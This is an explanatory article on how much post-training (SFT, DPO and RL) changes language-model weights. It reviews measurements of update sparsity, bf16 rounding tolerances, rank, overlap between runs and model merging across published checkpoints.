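# Sparsity and low rank of parameter updates in language model post-training

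## What a weight update is, and how its size is measured

A large language model computes its output using billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, developers fit the weights to a vast body of text. In post-training, they adjust the weights so that the model follows instructions, declines harmful requests or works through hard problems. The parameter update from a stage of training is the weights after that stage minus the weights before it. Many developers publish both sets of weights, so outsiders can calculate the update and study it.

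Researchers have mostly studied two properties of updates. Sparsity is the share of weights that training left unchanged. Rank is the number of independent patterns that make up the change to a matrix of weights. Measurements of the two look odd together. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found that most weights keep their values through reinforcement learning, yet the change to each matrix has almost the highest possible rank. In experiments that the AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025 in *LoRA Without Regret*, reinforcement learning that could make only rank-one changes did as well as training that could change every weight.

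The size of the update matters for alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. If safety training barely changes a model, the pretrained behavior may remain, and a little further training may bring it back. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, connects interest in rank to the hypothesis that alignment mostly teaches a model a style of answering.

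### Weight matrices and the stages of training

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A layer multiplies that vector x by a weight matrix W to get a new vector h = Wx. The entry in row i and column j of W sets how strongly the jth input number affects the ith output number. In the transformer, the standard design, each layer has four attention matrices that move information between tokens and two or three more that process each token separately. After dozens of layers, the model outputs a probability for each possible next token.

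In **pretraining**, the model predicts the next token of text from the web, books and code. After each batch, an optimizer, usually Adam, moves the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the right tokens more probable. The learning rate sets how far they move. According to Thinking Machines, the largest models have more than a trillion weights and are pretrained on tens of trillions of tokens, while post-training uses much smaller datasets.

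**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** keeps the next-token prediction task but uses prompts paired with example answers. Training raises the probability of each answer token given the prompt and the answer tokens before it. For a prompt x and answer y, it maximizes the sum of log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) over the answer's tokens.

**Direct preference optimization (DPO)** trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the starting model as a reference. The model generates no new answers during training.

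**Reinforcement learning (RL)** trains the model on answers it writes during training. Each answer receives a reward, and the optimizer makes high-reward answers more probable and low-reward answers less probable. In RL from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a separate model of human preferences. In RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answer, for instance by comparing it with the known solution to a math problem. Many training methods also subtract a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities differ from those of a reference model.

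Two RL algorithms come up often. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) compares the reward with a second network's prediction, and clips the objective so that a single batch gives little incentive to move a token's probability far. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps a similar clipped objective but drops the second network. It samples a group of answers to each prompt and scores each answer relative to the group's mean and standard deviation, as described in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026). Usage of "RL" varies, and Mukherjee and colleagues also apply it to DPO and similar preference methods, although DPO works from a fixed dataset.

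For any of these stages, write W₀ for a weight matrix before training and W₁ for the same matrix afterwards. The update is

ΔW = W₁ − W₀,

a matrix of the same shape. For the whole model, θ⁰ and θ¹ denote the full lists of n weights before and after. A model that went through SFT and then RL has a separate update for each stage, and the RL update leaves out everything that SFT had already changed.

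Subtracting an earlier model's weights from a later model's gives a meaningful update only if the later model was trained from the earlier one. Altaf found that the SFT release of the open model OLMo 2 1B did not share an initialization with the main release of its supposed base model. The difference between the two still looked like a plausible update by the usual rank measures.

The simplest measure of an update's size is its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing this by the norm of the original weights gives a relative size. For OLMo 2 1B, once Altaf had found the right parent model to compare against, the SFT update had a relative size of 9.8%, and the later DPO and RL updates were each below 0.5%. But a large change to a few weights can have the same norm as a tiny change to all of them.

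### Counting unchanged weights

Mukherjee and colleagues define update sparsity as

sparsity(θ⁰, θ¹) = 1 − ‖θ¹ − θ⁰‖₀ / n,

where ‖·‖₀ counts the entries that are not zero. If 700 million of a model's billion weights keep their values, the update sparsity is 70%. The trained model itself does not become sparse, since an unchanged weight is usually some nonzero number that stayed where it was. The weights that did change make up the subnetwork of that training run. Sparsity also depends on the interval: two consecutive optimizer steps usually differ in far fewer weights than the start and end of a run.

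Deciding whether a weight has changed takes some care because of how computers store it. Developers store and run most models in bfloat16 (bf16), a 16-bit format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction. The exponent selects a range between neighboring powers of two, and the seven fraction bits divide that range into 2⁷ = 128 equal steps. The bf16 values between 2^e and 2^(e+1) are therefore 2^(e−7) apart, and this spacing is wider for weights of larger magnitude.

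| Size of the weight | Gap to the next bf16 value | Is one step larger than 10⁻⁵? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.031 to 0.063 (2⁻⁵ to 2⁻⁴) | 0.00024 | yes |
| 0.0078 to 0.0156 (2⁻⁷ to 2⁻⁶) | 0.000061 | yes |
| 0.0020 to 0.0039 (2⁻⁹ to 2⁻⁸) | 0.000015 | yes |
| 0.0010 to 0.0020 (2⁻¹⁰ to 2⁻⁹) | 0.0000076 | no |
| 0.00012 to 0.00024 (2⁻¹³ to 2⁻¹²) | 0.00000095 | no |

Training systems commonly keep a second, 32-bit copy of the weights, called the master weights, where changes too small for bf16 can add up. The same update can therefore be dense in the master weights and sparse in the bf16 weights. In the GRPO run that *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) describes, an optimizer update changed 99.46% of the master weights but fewer than 1% of the bf16 weights.

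Mukherjee and colleagues use an absolute tolerance: two bf16 values count as equal if they differ by no more than 10⁻⁵. This is harmless for a weight of 0.02, because the nearest other value is about 0.00012 away. But below 2⁻⁹, or roughly 0.002, neighboring values are at most 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ apart, so a weight can move by one full step and still count as unchanged. Smaller weights can move by more steps without being detected. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a weight that doubles from 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁶, which still counts as unchanged even though doubling moves a bf16 number by 128 steps.

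Zhu and colleagues also think the absolute test can err the other way, by flagging changes in large weights that bf16 never recorded. Their example compares 1024.001 with 1024.002, but bf16 can hold neither number, so the example doesn't apply to stored bf16 weights. Any difference between two stored bf16 values is a real change, so the tolerance can overstate sparsity but cannot understate it. How much it overstates sparsity depends on the model. When Mukherjee and colleagues tightened the tolerance from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁸, the measured sparsity of one PPO-trained math model fell from 81% to 52%, while that of a GRPO-trained model from DeepSeek stayed at about 68%.

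The alternative that Zhu and colleagues propose scales with the weight. It counts a weight w and its later value ŵ as unchanged when

|ŵ − w| ≤ η · max(|w|, |ŵ|), with η = 10⁻³.

Neighboring bf16 values differ by at least 2⁻⁸, or about 0.39%, of the larger one. A relative test with a 0.1% threshold therefore counts two ordinary nonzero bf16 numbers as equal only if they are identical. For these numbers, the test is equivalent to checking whether the stored bits match, which Miahi and Belilovsky do directly.

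### Exact rank and effective rank

The exact rank of a matrix is the largest number of its rows that are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a combination of the others. It can be no larger than the matrix's smaller dimension. In a rank-one matrix, every row is a multiple of a single row. A rank-one update to a layer shifts the output along one fixed direction, by an amount that depends on how much of one pattern is present in the input. An update of rank r combines r such shifts.

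Exact rank has an obvious weakness as a measure of real updates, which is that a contribution of one part in a million counts as much as the dominant one. A trace of random noise is enough to give almost any matrix full rank. Singular value decomposition (SVD) makes the relative contributions visible by writing the matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces in order of size:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ.

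Each vᵢ is an input pattern and each uᵢ an output direction, all of length one. The matrix turns vᵢ into uᵢ scaled by the singular value σᵢ. The input patterns are perpendicular to each other, and so are the output directions. The number of nonzero singular values is the exact rank, and the sum of their squares is the square of the Frobenius norm. Keeping only the k pieces with the largest singular values gives the closest rank-k matrix to the original.

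The effective rank is the smallest number of singular values whose squares make up a stated share, such as 99%, of the total sum of squares. The choice of share can change the result greatly when an update has many singular values that are negligible individually but not in total. For example, a 1000 × 1000 update with one singular value of 10 and 999 of 0.1 has an exact rank of 1,000. The largest singular value accounts for 91% of the sum of squares, so the effective rank is 1 at a 90% share but 891 at 99%.

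Altaf calls this quantity the energy rank, computes it at 90%, and uses "effective rank" for an entropy-based measure. Another common measure, stable rank, divides the sum of squares by the square of the largest singular value; in the example it is 1.1. None of these measures depends on the overall scale of ΔW. Interpreting them requires a baseline. In random matrices with the same shapes as those in a small Qwen model (Qwen is Alibaba's family of open models), Altaf found that 72% of the singular values held 90% of the sum of squares, so an effective rank somewhat below the maximum is not evidence of structure.

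### Sparse and low-rank are independent properties

The number of weights an update changes and the rank of the update are different measures of its size, as a pair of 4 × 4 updates shows.

```
Update A: 0.01 times the identity      Update B: 0.01 everywhere

  0.01  0     0     0                    0.01  0.01  0.01  0.01
  0     0.01  0     0                    0.01  0.01  0.01  0.01
  0     0     0.01  0                    0.01  0.01  0.01  0.01
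  0     0     0     0.01                 0.01  0.01  0.01  0.01
```

Update A changes 4 of the 16 entries, or 25%, so its sparsity is 75%. No row is a combination of the others, so its exact rank is 4, the maximum. Its effective rank at 99% is also 4, because its singular values are all equal, at 0.01. Update B changes every entry and has a sparsity of zero. Its rows are identical, so its rank is 1, and its only nonzero singular value is 0.04.

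An update can also be both sparse and low-rank, or neither. An update that changes a single entry is sparse and has rank one, and an update filled with random numbers is dense and almost certainly full-rank.

The larger the matrix, the smaller the share of entries an update must change to have full rank. In a 4096 × 4096 matrix, a common size in models with several billion weights, an update equal to a nonzero multiple of the identity changes 0.024% of the entries and has rank 4,096. The changes need not lie on the diagonal. Random changes to 1% of the entries would put about 41 in each row, and a matrix like that almost always has full rank. The finding that RL updates are sparse and nearly full-rank is therefore consistent with what we should expect, since a sparse update should have high exact rank unless the changed weights fall in only a few rows or columns, or their values follow some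 shared pattern.

### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, imposes a low rank from the start. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed freezing the original matrix W and training a pair of thin matrices beside it. In the form now in general use,

W′ = W + (α/r)BA.

If W has d_out rows and d_in columns, B has d_out rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d_in columns. The product BA has the same shape as W but a rank of at most r. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the adapter has no effect until the first optimizer step. The constant α sets the adapter's scale, and Thinking Machines found that dividing α by r keeps the best learning rate roughly the same across ranks. After training, the developer can add (α/r)BA to W, and the model then runs as fast as it did without the adapter.

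An adapter has r × (d_in + d_out) trainable numbers. At rank 1, an adapter for a 4096 × 4096 matrix has 8,192, while the matrix itself has 16,777,216, or 2,048 times as many. A LoRA update is still usually dense before rounding. At rank 1, each entry is a scaled product of one number from matrix B and one from matrix A, so an entry changes unless one of those two numbers is zero, much as in update B.

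LoRA experiments therefore test something different from what measurements of ΔW show. If a rank-1 adapter matches full fine-tuning, in which every weight may change, then some rank-1 update was enough for the task. Full fine-tuning may still produce an update of much higher rank, because ordinary training does not reward low rank.

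## What released models show: how many weights change, and which

A checkpoint is a saved copy of all of a model's weights. Researchers can compare published checkpoints from before and after a stage of training without training anything themselves, so they can study even models that few outsiders could afford to train.

### How many weights change

Mukherjee and colleagues did this for ten models published on Hugging Face, whose developers had used seven algorithms: PPO, GRPO, DPO, ORPO, SimPO, KTO and PRIME. ORPO and SimPO are relatives of DPO that need no reference model, KTO trains on single answers labeled good or bad, and PRIME is an RL method that also rewards intermediate steps. Only four of the models learned from answers they wrote during training, while the other six learned from fixed preference datasets.

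| Model | Algorithm | Wrote its own training answers? | Unchanged, tolerance 10⁻⁵ | Unchanged, tolerance 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B | KTO | no | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| Tulu 3 70B | DPO | no | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | SimPO | no | 86.5% | 79.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | GRPO | yes | 86.0% | not given |
| Tulu 3 8B | DPO | no | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | KTO | no | 81.2% | not given |
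| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | PPO | yes | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| Eurus-2 7B | PRIME | yes | 77.0% | 75.3% |
| Mistral ORPO beta 7B | ORPO | no | 76.9% | 73.2% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | GRPO | yes | 68.5% | 68.1% |

At the looser tolerance, which Mukherjee and colleagues use for their headline result, between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights were unchanged. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86.0% were unchanged, even though DeepSeek applied RL directly to a pretrained model, with no SFT in between, for more than 8,000 steps. Mukherjee and colleagues also measured the SFT stages of Tulu 8B, Tulu 70B and Eurus-2 7B, which left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged.

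The tighter tolerance brings some of the highest figures down a long way, as the KTO-trained Eurus model shows. The appendix also covers an ORPO model that is absent from the main results and kept only 53% of its weights even at the looser tolerance, so 68.5% is not a floor. (The main table and the appendix attach the 86.5% figure for SimPO to different versions of Llama 3 8B.)

Zhu and colleagues repeated the measurement on a mostly newer set of models, using their bf16-aware test, which detects any change in the stored bits.

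| Starting model | Trained model | Training | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | SFT | 0.6% |
| Qwen 1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | SFT | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | UniReason 14B, SFT version | SFT | 18.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | ProRL v2 | RL, mixed tasks | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | ProRL | RL, mixed tasks | 38.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepCoder | RL, code | 45.5% |
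| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Archer-Code | RL, code | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepScaleR | RL, math | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Polaris-7B | RL, math | 61.7% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | UniReason 14B, RL version | RL, math | 68.3% |
| Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | Klear-Reasoner-8B | RL, math and code | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | Polaris-4B | RL, math | 79.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Zhu and colleagues' own run | RL, math | 79.7% |
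| Qwen3-8B-Base | GT-Qwen3-8B | RL, math | 79.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | UloRL | RL, math | 91.7% |

The gap between SFT and RL remains under the stricter test, but the lowest share of unchanged weights for RL is now 36%. The drop comes partly from the test and partly from the models. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) helps to separate the two by applying the old tolerance of 10⁻⁵ to two of the checkpoints that Zhu and colleagues had counted. DeepScaleR had 77.4% of its weights unchanged, compared with 53.8% under the stricter test, and DeepCoder had 70.3%, compared with 45.5%. The choice of test therefore changes the figures for these models by about 24 percentage points, and under the old test both fall within the original range of 68.5% to 96.0%.

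Longer training probably explains some of the rest. The two ProRL models had the lowest figures, 7 to 17 points below the other three runs from the same starting model, and the ProRL recipe ran for over 3,000 steps. Their more varied training data may also have contributed, but the unchanged share has also fallen within single runs. Mukherjee and colleagues followed a PRIME run through 21 checkpoints and saw the share fall before it leveled off near 80%. Wu and colleagues saw a gradual fall in PPO runs on models with 1 and 4 billion weights.

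Under the strict test, the share of weights left unchanged ranges from 68% to 92% in the Qwen3 models, so being newer does not by itself lower it. The lowest values all come from one small model with 1.5 billion weights. This fits what Mukherjee and colleagues noticed within model families, where larger models tended to keep more of their weights unchanged.

SFT can change fewer weights than RL. At the 10⁻⁵ tolerance, Wu and colleagues found that 60.4% of the weights were unchanged in MiniMath, an SFT model, but only 46.5% in Qwen2.5-Math-7B-GPG, an RL model. The share of weights changed also varies widely among RL models, even those trained from the same starting model. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (Yuan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared three agents (models that act through tools or over many steps) that different groups had trained with RL from the same Qwen2.5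 7B model. Training changed 3.2% of the weights in the coding agent, 46.2% in the tool-use agent and 54.3% in the long-context memory agent.

One count differs from all the others. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports that roughly 98% of parameters changed in every post-trained variant of Qwen3-14B, including the RL one, whereas Zhu and colleagues found that RL changed 31.7% of the weights of Qwen3-14B-Base. A difference in tolerance could not easily explain the gap, because Zhu and colleagues already count every change in the stored bits. The gap could come from comparing against a different parent model or from counting in 32-bit precision. Until someone reconciles the two figures, the 98% count is weak evidence against a pattern that several groups have found in dozens of checkpoints.

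### Which layers and matrices change

In a DPO model and a PRIME model, Mukherjee and colleagues found similar sparsity in nearly every layer and every type of matrix. Training only a few layers therefore could not reproduce these updates.

The exception was layer normalization, which rescales each token's vector between the larger operations. Its weights hardly changed. Rounding may partly explain this, because normalization weights tend to be much larger than the entries of a weight matrix, and bf16 rounds larger numbers more coarsely.

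Changes are also spread evenly in a single training step. *AuroraRL* (2026), which describes a system for running RL over decentralized networks, reports one update to Qwen3-4B that changed 1.12% of the bf16 weights. The changed weights were in every layer and spread uniformly over the weight matrices.

Like Mukherjee and colleagues, Wu and colleagues found that RL changed the transformer layers by a fairly stable amount regardless of depth. They write that most RL updates occur in the "intermediate layers", by which they mean all the transformer layers. RL changed few weights in the embedding, which turns tokens into vectors at the input, or in the output head, which turns vectors into token probabilities. SFT differed mainly at the output head, which it changed substantially.

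Finer measurements do show some differences between weight matrices. *PRISM* (2026) counts only weights that moved by more than 1% of their value, which is at least two steps in bf16. By this measure, RL changed the value and output matrices of the attention layers most: 5.7% and 5.6% of their weights in IBM's Granite 3.3, and 8.5% and 7.2% in Nvidia's Nemotron-H. These two matrices determine what information attention passes on, while the query and key matrices determine which tokens it comes from. The distribution was almost the same, within 1.8 percentage points, with or without mid-training, an extra stage between pretraining and post-training.

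Weight changes that are spread evenly across layers can still have uneven effects inside the model. In a GRPO run on Qwen2.5-1.5B, *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) found that activations, the vectors the model computes as it processes and generates text, reorganized most around layer 12, while the early and late layers stayed comparatively stable. This is compatible with each layer having changed the same share of its weights, because a layer's activations depend on the weights of all the layers before it as well as its own.

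### Whether separate runs change the same weights

If RL changes a fifth of a model's weights, a second run might change the same fifth or a different one. Mukherjee and colleagues calculated what share of the weights changed by one run were also changed by the other. They can compare this share with the overlap expected by chance. If the second run had picked 36.7% of all weights at random, it would have included about 36.7% of the weights the first run changed.

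| What differed between the runs | Share of run 1's changed weights that run 2 also changed (by chance) | Share of run 2's changed weights that run 1 also changed (by chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 60.5% (36.7%) | 60.6% (36.7%) |
| Training data | 26.7% (14.6%) | 67.1% (36.7%) |
| Seed, data and algorithm | 59.1% (23.0%) | 33.2% (12.9%) |

In the last row, run 1 used DPO and run 2 used PRIME, and both started from the same SFT model. The two percentages differ because PRIME changed 23.0% of the model's weights and DPO changed 12.9%. The second percentage could not have exceeded 56%, even if PRIME had changed every weight that DPO did. Across the whole model, 7.6% of weights changed in both runs, about two and a half times the 3.0% expected by chance.

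This is good evidence that the starting model influences which weights change. It is weaker evidence that RL always updates the same subnetwork, because when only the random seed was different, about 40% of the weights that changed were different ones.

Zhu and colleagues compared five public RL models trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B in pairs by Jaccard overlap, the number of weights that both runs changed divided by the number that at least one of them changed. They report it for the matrices of one layer, the 13th. For the query matrix, the average over pairs was 0.58, moderately above the chance level of 0.43, and the other matrices had similar values. The chance level is high because these runs changed so many weights. If two runs each changed 60% of a matrix, a Jaccard overlap of 0.58 would mean that 73% of the weights changed in one run had also changed in the other, compared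 with the 60% expected by chance.

The three agents that Yuan and colleagues studied also changed more of the same weights than chance would predict. The researchers emphasize the weights that only one agent changed, which make up 6.3% of the coding agent's changed weights, 40.8% of the tool-use agent's and 47.5% of the memory agent's. If each agent had changed the same number of weights at random, these shares would have been about 25%, 44% and 52%. The overlap is well above chance for the coding agent, which changed the fewest weights, but only slightly above chance for the other two.

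All of these baselines treat every weight as equally likely to change. In bf16, an update of a given size is more likely to change a small weight than a large one, and runs from the same starting model begin with the same small weights. Some of the overlap would therefore appear even if the runs had learned nothing in common. None of these comparisons includes a baseline that matches weights by size, which would show how much of the overlap arises this way.

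The changed weights also form stripes, which Zhu and colleagues found by mapping how many of their five runs had changed each weight. The stripes ran along rows in the query, key and value matrices and down columns in the attention output matrix. Rows of the first three matrices produce the internal coordinates of the attention heads, and columns of the output matrix read from such coordinates, so both kinds of stripe correspond to particular coordinates within the heads. In a run that Zhu and colleagues trained themselves, the pattern of rows with many changes and rows with few was already present after 240 steps and kept its shape through step 1,200, while the total number of changed weights grew. They saw similar stripes in Llama and Mistral models. They attribute the stripes to RL avoiding the principal weights of the pretrained model, an explanation discussed in a later section.

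### Shared positions and unrelated directions

Two runs can change the same weights in quite different ways. Cosine similarity measures whether two updates point the same way. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their norms. It is 1 for the same direction, −1 for opposite directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Wu and colleagues calculated it layer by layer for two pairs of RL models, one pair with 1.5 billion weights and one with 7 billion, and found values near zero almost everywhere.

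This does not conflict with the overlap results, which measure only whether a weight changed. Suppose one run changes four weights by (+1, +1, −1, −1) and another changes the same four by (+1, −1, +1, −1). The overlap is complete, but the products of the paired changes sum to zero, so the cosine similarity is zero.

Real models show nearly this pattern. In the 7-billion-weight pair, one run changed 14.3% of the weights and the other changed 23.3%. By chance, 3.3% would have changed in both, but 11.5% did. In about half of those shared positions (5.6% of all weights), the two runs moved the weight in opposite directions, as expected if the directions were random. Plausibly, the starting model largely determines which stored weights move easily, while the training data and the randomness of sampled answers determine which way they move.

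*When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (McClendon, 2026) measured how similar such updates are in two copies of Qwen3-8B, one trained with RL on easier tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday digital chores, and the other on harder ones. The cosine similarity of the updates was 0.06 to 0.10, compared with less than 0.0001 for random adapters of the same shape and about 0.8 for two checkpoints from the same run. Their signs agreed in 51.9% of shared positions. The two runs had therefore learned a little in common. The positions they changed overlapped by 65%, but this is weak evidence about RL because the runs used LoRA adapters, which change nearly the same entries by design.

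In *Sparsity Curse*, the pair DeepScaleR and DeepCoder is an exception to the pattern. Both changed 18.5% of the weights, but their changes had opposite signs in only a tenth of those positions. Training on math and on code may change a model's weights in similar directions, or the two models may share part of their training history. A shared history would also matter for the overlap results, because both models are among the five that Zhu and colleagues treated as independent.

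Wu and colleagues looked at directions because of model merging, in which developers combine the weights of several fine-tuned models to get one model with all their skills. The simplest method averages the weights. Merging the 7-billion-weight RL pair this way gave a model that scored 82.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and 63.0% on the harder MATH benchmark, below the parents' mean scores of 89.1% and 76.3%. For a pair of SFT models, the merged model scored higher than the parents' mean, with 94.2% against 86.5% on GSM8K and 71.9% against 58.5% on MATH. Wu and colleagues call the drop after merging RL models the sparsity curse, and attribute it to RL runs finding separate, fragile shortcuts that averaging destroys.

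The drop in scores is large, but there are several reasons to doubt that unrelated directions cause it:

- Updates from supervised training are usually unrelated too. According to *DivMerge* (2025), cosine similarities between the updates of models fine-tuned for different tasks are typically close to zero, and researchers on merging generally take this as a sign that the models will combine well.
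- The merged RL model did worse than the model that both parents had started from, which scored 86.0% and 71.5%. Averaging halves each parent's update wherever the other parent made no change. If that were the only problem, the merged model should have landed somewhere between the starting model and its parents.
- Averaging also failed for two models that were not independent. E1-Math lost 7.4 points on GSM8K and 10.6 on MATH when merged with DeepScaleR, relative to the parents' average. But *Scalable Chain of Thoughts via Elastic Reasoning* (2025) describes E1-Math as trained from DeepScaleR, and their changes had opposite signs in only 0.56% of all weights.

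Other RL models have merged without much trouble. McClendon merged his two specialists and compared the result with a model trained on both sets of tasks at once. The two merged versions completed 14.3% and 15.5% of 168 test tasks, and the jointly trained model completed 16.1%, a difference well within noise. With one seed per model and about ten rounds of RL, this test could have missed a moderate drop in performance, and the merged models did worse when scored with partial credit. Yuan and colleagues think the main problem is dilution, since averaging three models shrinks a change made by only one of them to a third of its size. They kept such changes at full strength or slightly above it, and their merged agent outperformed the specialized agents on average across 12 tasks. Wu and colleagues got poor results when they applied that method to their own math models, so whether it works may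 depend on the kind of RL model. The claim that near-zero cosines make RL models hard to merge is therefore not well supported, although the finding that the cosines are near zero is.

### What a pair of checkpoints cannot show

Developers chose the training recipes behind public checkpoints for other purposes. SFT and RL recipes differ in data, objective, number of steps and often starting point, since RL usually begins from a model that has already been through SFT.

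The checkpoints in the original comparison also differ in learning rate. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) looked up the rates for *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* and found a median of 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the SFT models and 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the RL and preference models, a tenfold difference. For Eurus-2 7B, the SFT rate was 40 times the rate of the PRIME stage that followed. The difference in learning rates could explain much of the gap in sparsity without any special property of RL.

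But the learning rate cannot be the only factor. Mistral ORPO beta was trained at 8 × 10⁻⁶, a higher rate than either Tulu SFT model, yet about three quarters of its weights did not change. The two versions of UniReason 14B are a somewhat fairer comparison, because they share a starting model and reach similar math performance. SFT left 18.8% of the weights unchanged and RL left 68.3%. Models with similar scores may still have had very different learning rates and numbers of steps. Separating these causes requires new training runs that vary one factor at a time.

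Checkpoints also record only the weights' values at the moment of saving, so a weight that changed and then returned to its original value looks the same as one that never changed. In the PRIME run with 21 saved checkpoints, Mukherjee and colleagues estimated that 20% of the weights ended up changed, about 8% changed at some point and returned, and 72% never changed. The 72% includes any weights that changed and returned between checkpoints, or whose changes were too small for bf16 to record.

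## How low the rank of an update is, and how much of it can be discarded

Mukherjee and colleagues found that updates are nearly full rank. They measured the rank of the update to each matrix as a percentage of the maximum and averaged it over the model. The average was 99.8% for Tulu 8B (DPO), 99.5% for Eurus 7B (PRIME), 99.4% for DeepSeekMath 7B (GRPO) and 99.2% for Llama 3 8B (KTO).

In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) kept only the largest SVD component of each RL update, which is a matrix of rank one. The resulting models scored on average 99.17% as high on reasoning tests as the fully trained ones.

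Both results can be right, since an update matrix can have full rank even when one direction produces most of the improvement in performance. But the first result is less informative than it looks, and the second depends on how the experiment was done.

### Why nearly full rank is expected

*Singularity of sparse random matrices* (Ferber, Kwan and Sauermann, 2020) gives a short proof of a known result about n × n matrices whose entries are independently one with probability p and zero otherwise. For large n, such a matrix almost surely has full rank if p is slightly above ln(n)/n. If p is slightly below ln(n)/n, it almost surely does not, because some rows or columns are likely to be all zeros. For n = 4096, the threshold is 0.2%, or about eight entries per row. RL typically changes 5% to 30% of the weights, which would be 200 to 1,200 per row.

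The nonzero entries of real updates take many different values, not just 1. Basak and Rudelson (2015), in *Invertibility of Sparse non-Hermitian matrices*, study matrices with random values in the nonzero positions and find that densities of the same order are enough for invertibility.

A sparse update of full rank could have begun as a change of rank one. Suppose that training made a rank-one change abᵀ, with no zeros in a or b, and that something then erased most of its entries at random. The remaining matrix is the zero-one pattern of surviving positions, with row i multiplied by aᵢ and column j by bⱼ. Multiplying rows and columns by nonzero numbers does not change the rank, so this matrix has the same rank as the pattern. By the result for zeros and ones, that rank is almost surely full.

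The threshold is only a guide, because real updates have the stripes that Zhu and colleagues mapped. Stripes may also explain why the averages fall slightly short of 100%, since each row with no changes lowers the maximum possible rank by one. In a 4096 × 4096 matrix, a shortfall of 0.2% to 0.8% is 8 to 33 units of rank.

Approximate measures of rank can be just as uninformative. Altaf counted the singular values of an SFT update that were at least 1% of the largest, and the count was 97% of full rank. The same count for the difference between two random initializations of the model, which is pure noise, was 99.6% of full rank.

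### Keeping only the largest component

Cai and colleagues tested what the update does, which no count of singular values can show. For each matrix's update ΔW, they:

1. computed the SVD and kept only the largest component, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ;
2. multiplied that component by a factor α, so that its norm matched the norm of the whole update;
3. added the result to the starting weights and tested the model.

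The tests included MATH-500, a set of 500 competition math problems, and the AIME, a harder high-school competition. The RL models were trained with several algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and GRPO's variant DAPO. Some rank-one models did better than the fully trained ones. The rank-one models lagged slightly early in training but caught up at later checkpoints.

For contrast, Cai and colleagues did the same to models trained with SFT, DPO, ordinary distillation and on-policy distillation. Ordinary distillation is SFT on answers written by a stronger model. In on-policy distillation, the model writes its own answers and learns from the stronger model's token probabilities. The last two columns give MATH-500 scores as a share of the fully trained model's score.

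| Training | Average norm of the update | Largest component's share of the norm | Score with the largest component | Score with the top 90% of components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 21.24 | 12.6% | 1.5% | 23.25% |
| SFT | 10.75 | 7.7% | 2.5% | 46.75% |
| On-policy distillation | 1.46 | 10.45% | 56.4% | 89.25% |
| DPO | 0.79 | 11.42% | 62.25% | 93.25% |
| RL (DAPO) | 0.01 | 19.3% | 100% | 100% |

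The table does not cleanly separate RL from SFT and distillation, although Cai and colleagues conclude that RL updates are approximately low-rank and that this property is "completely absent" in the other two. The largest component holds a bigger share of the norm in ordinary distillation than in DPO, but the distilled model kept only 1.5% of its score, while the DPO model kept 62%. Sorting the models by the size of their updates also sorts them exactly by score. *ReDraft, Don't Just Distill* (2026), which compares several training objectives for models that handle images and text, found that SFT updates were the most concentrated by three measures.

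### What the rescaling does

Cai and colleagues define the rescaling factor α as a ratio of "L2 norms", written ‖·‖₂. For a matrix, that symbol usually means the largest singular value, which is the same for the update and its largest component. Under that definition, α would always be 1 and the rescaling would do nothing. They must mean the Frobenius norm, since they report the component as a fraction of the total. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (Ye, Dang and colleagues, 2026) shares an author with the earlier study and repeats its procedure, and it uses the Frobenius norm explicitly.

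In the DAPO model, the largest component has 19.3% of the norm, so α is about 5. The rank-one model therefore not only drops the other components but also moves about five times as far in the leading direction as training did.

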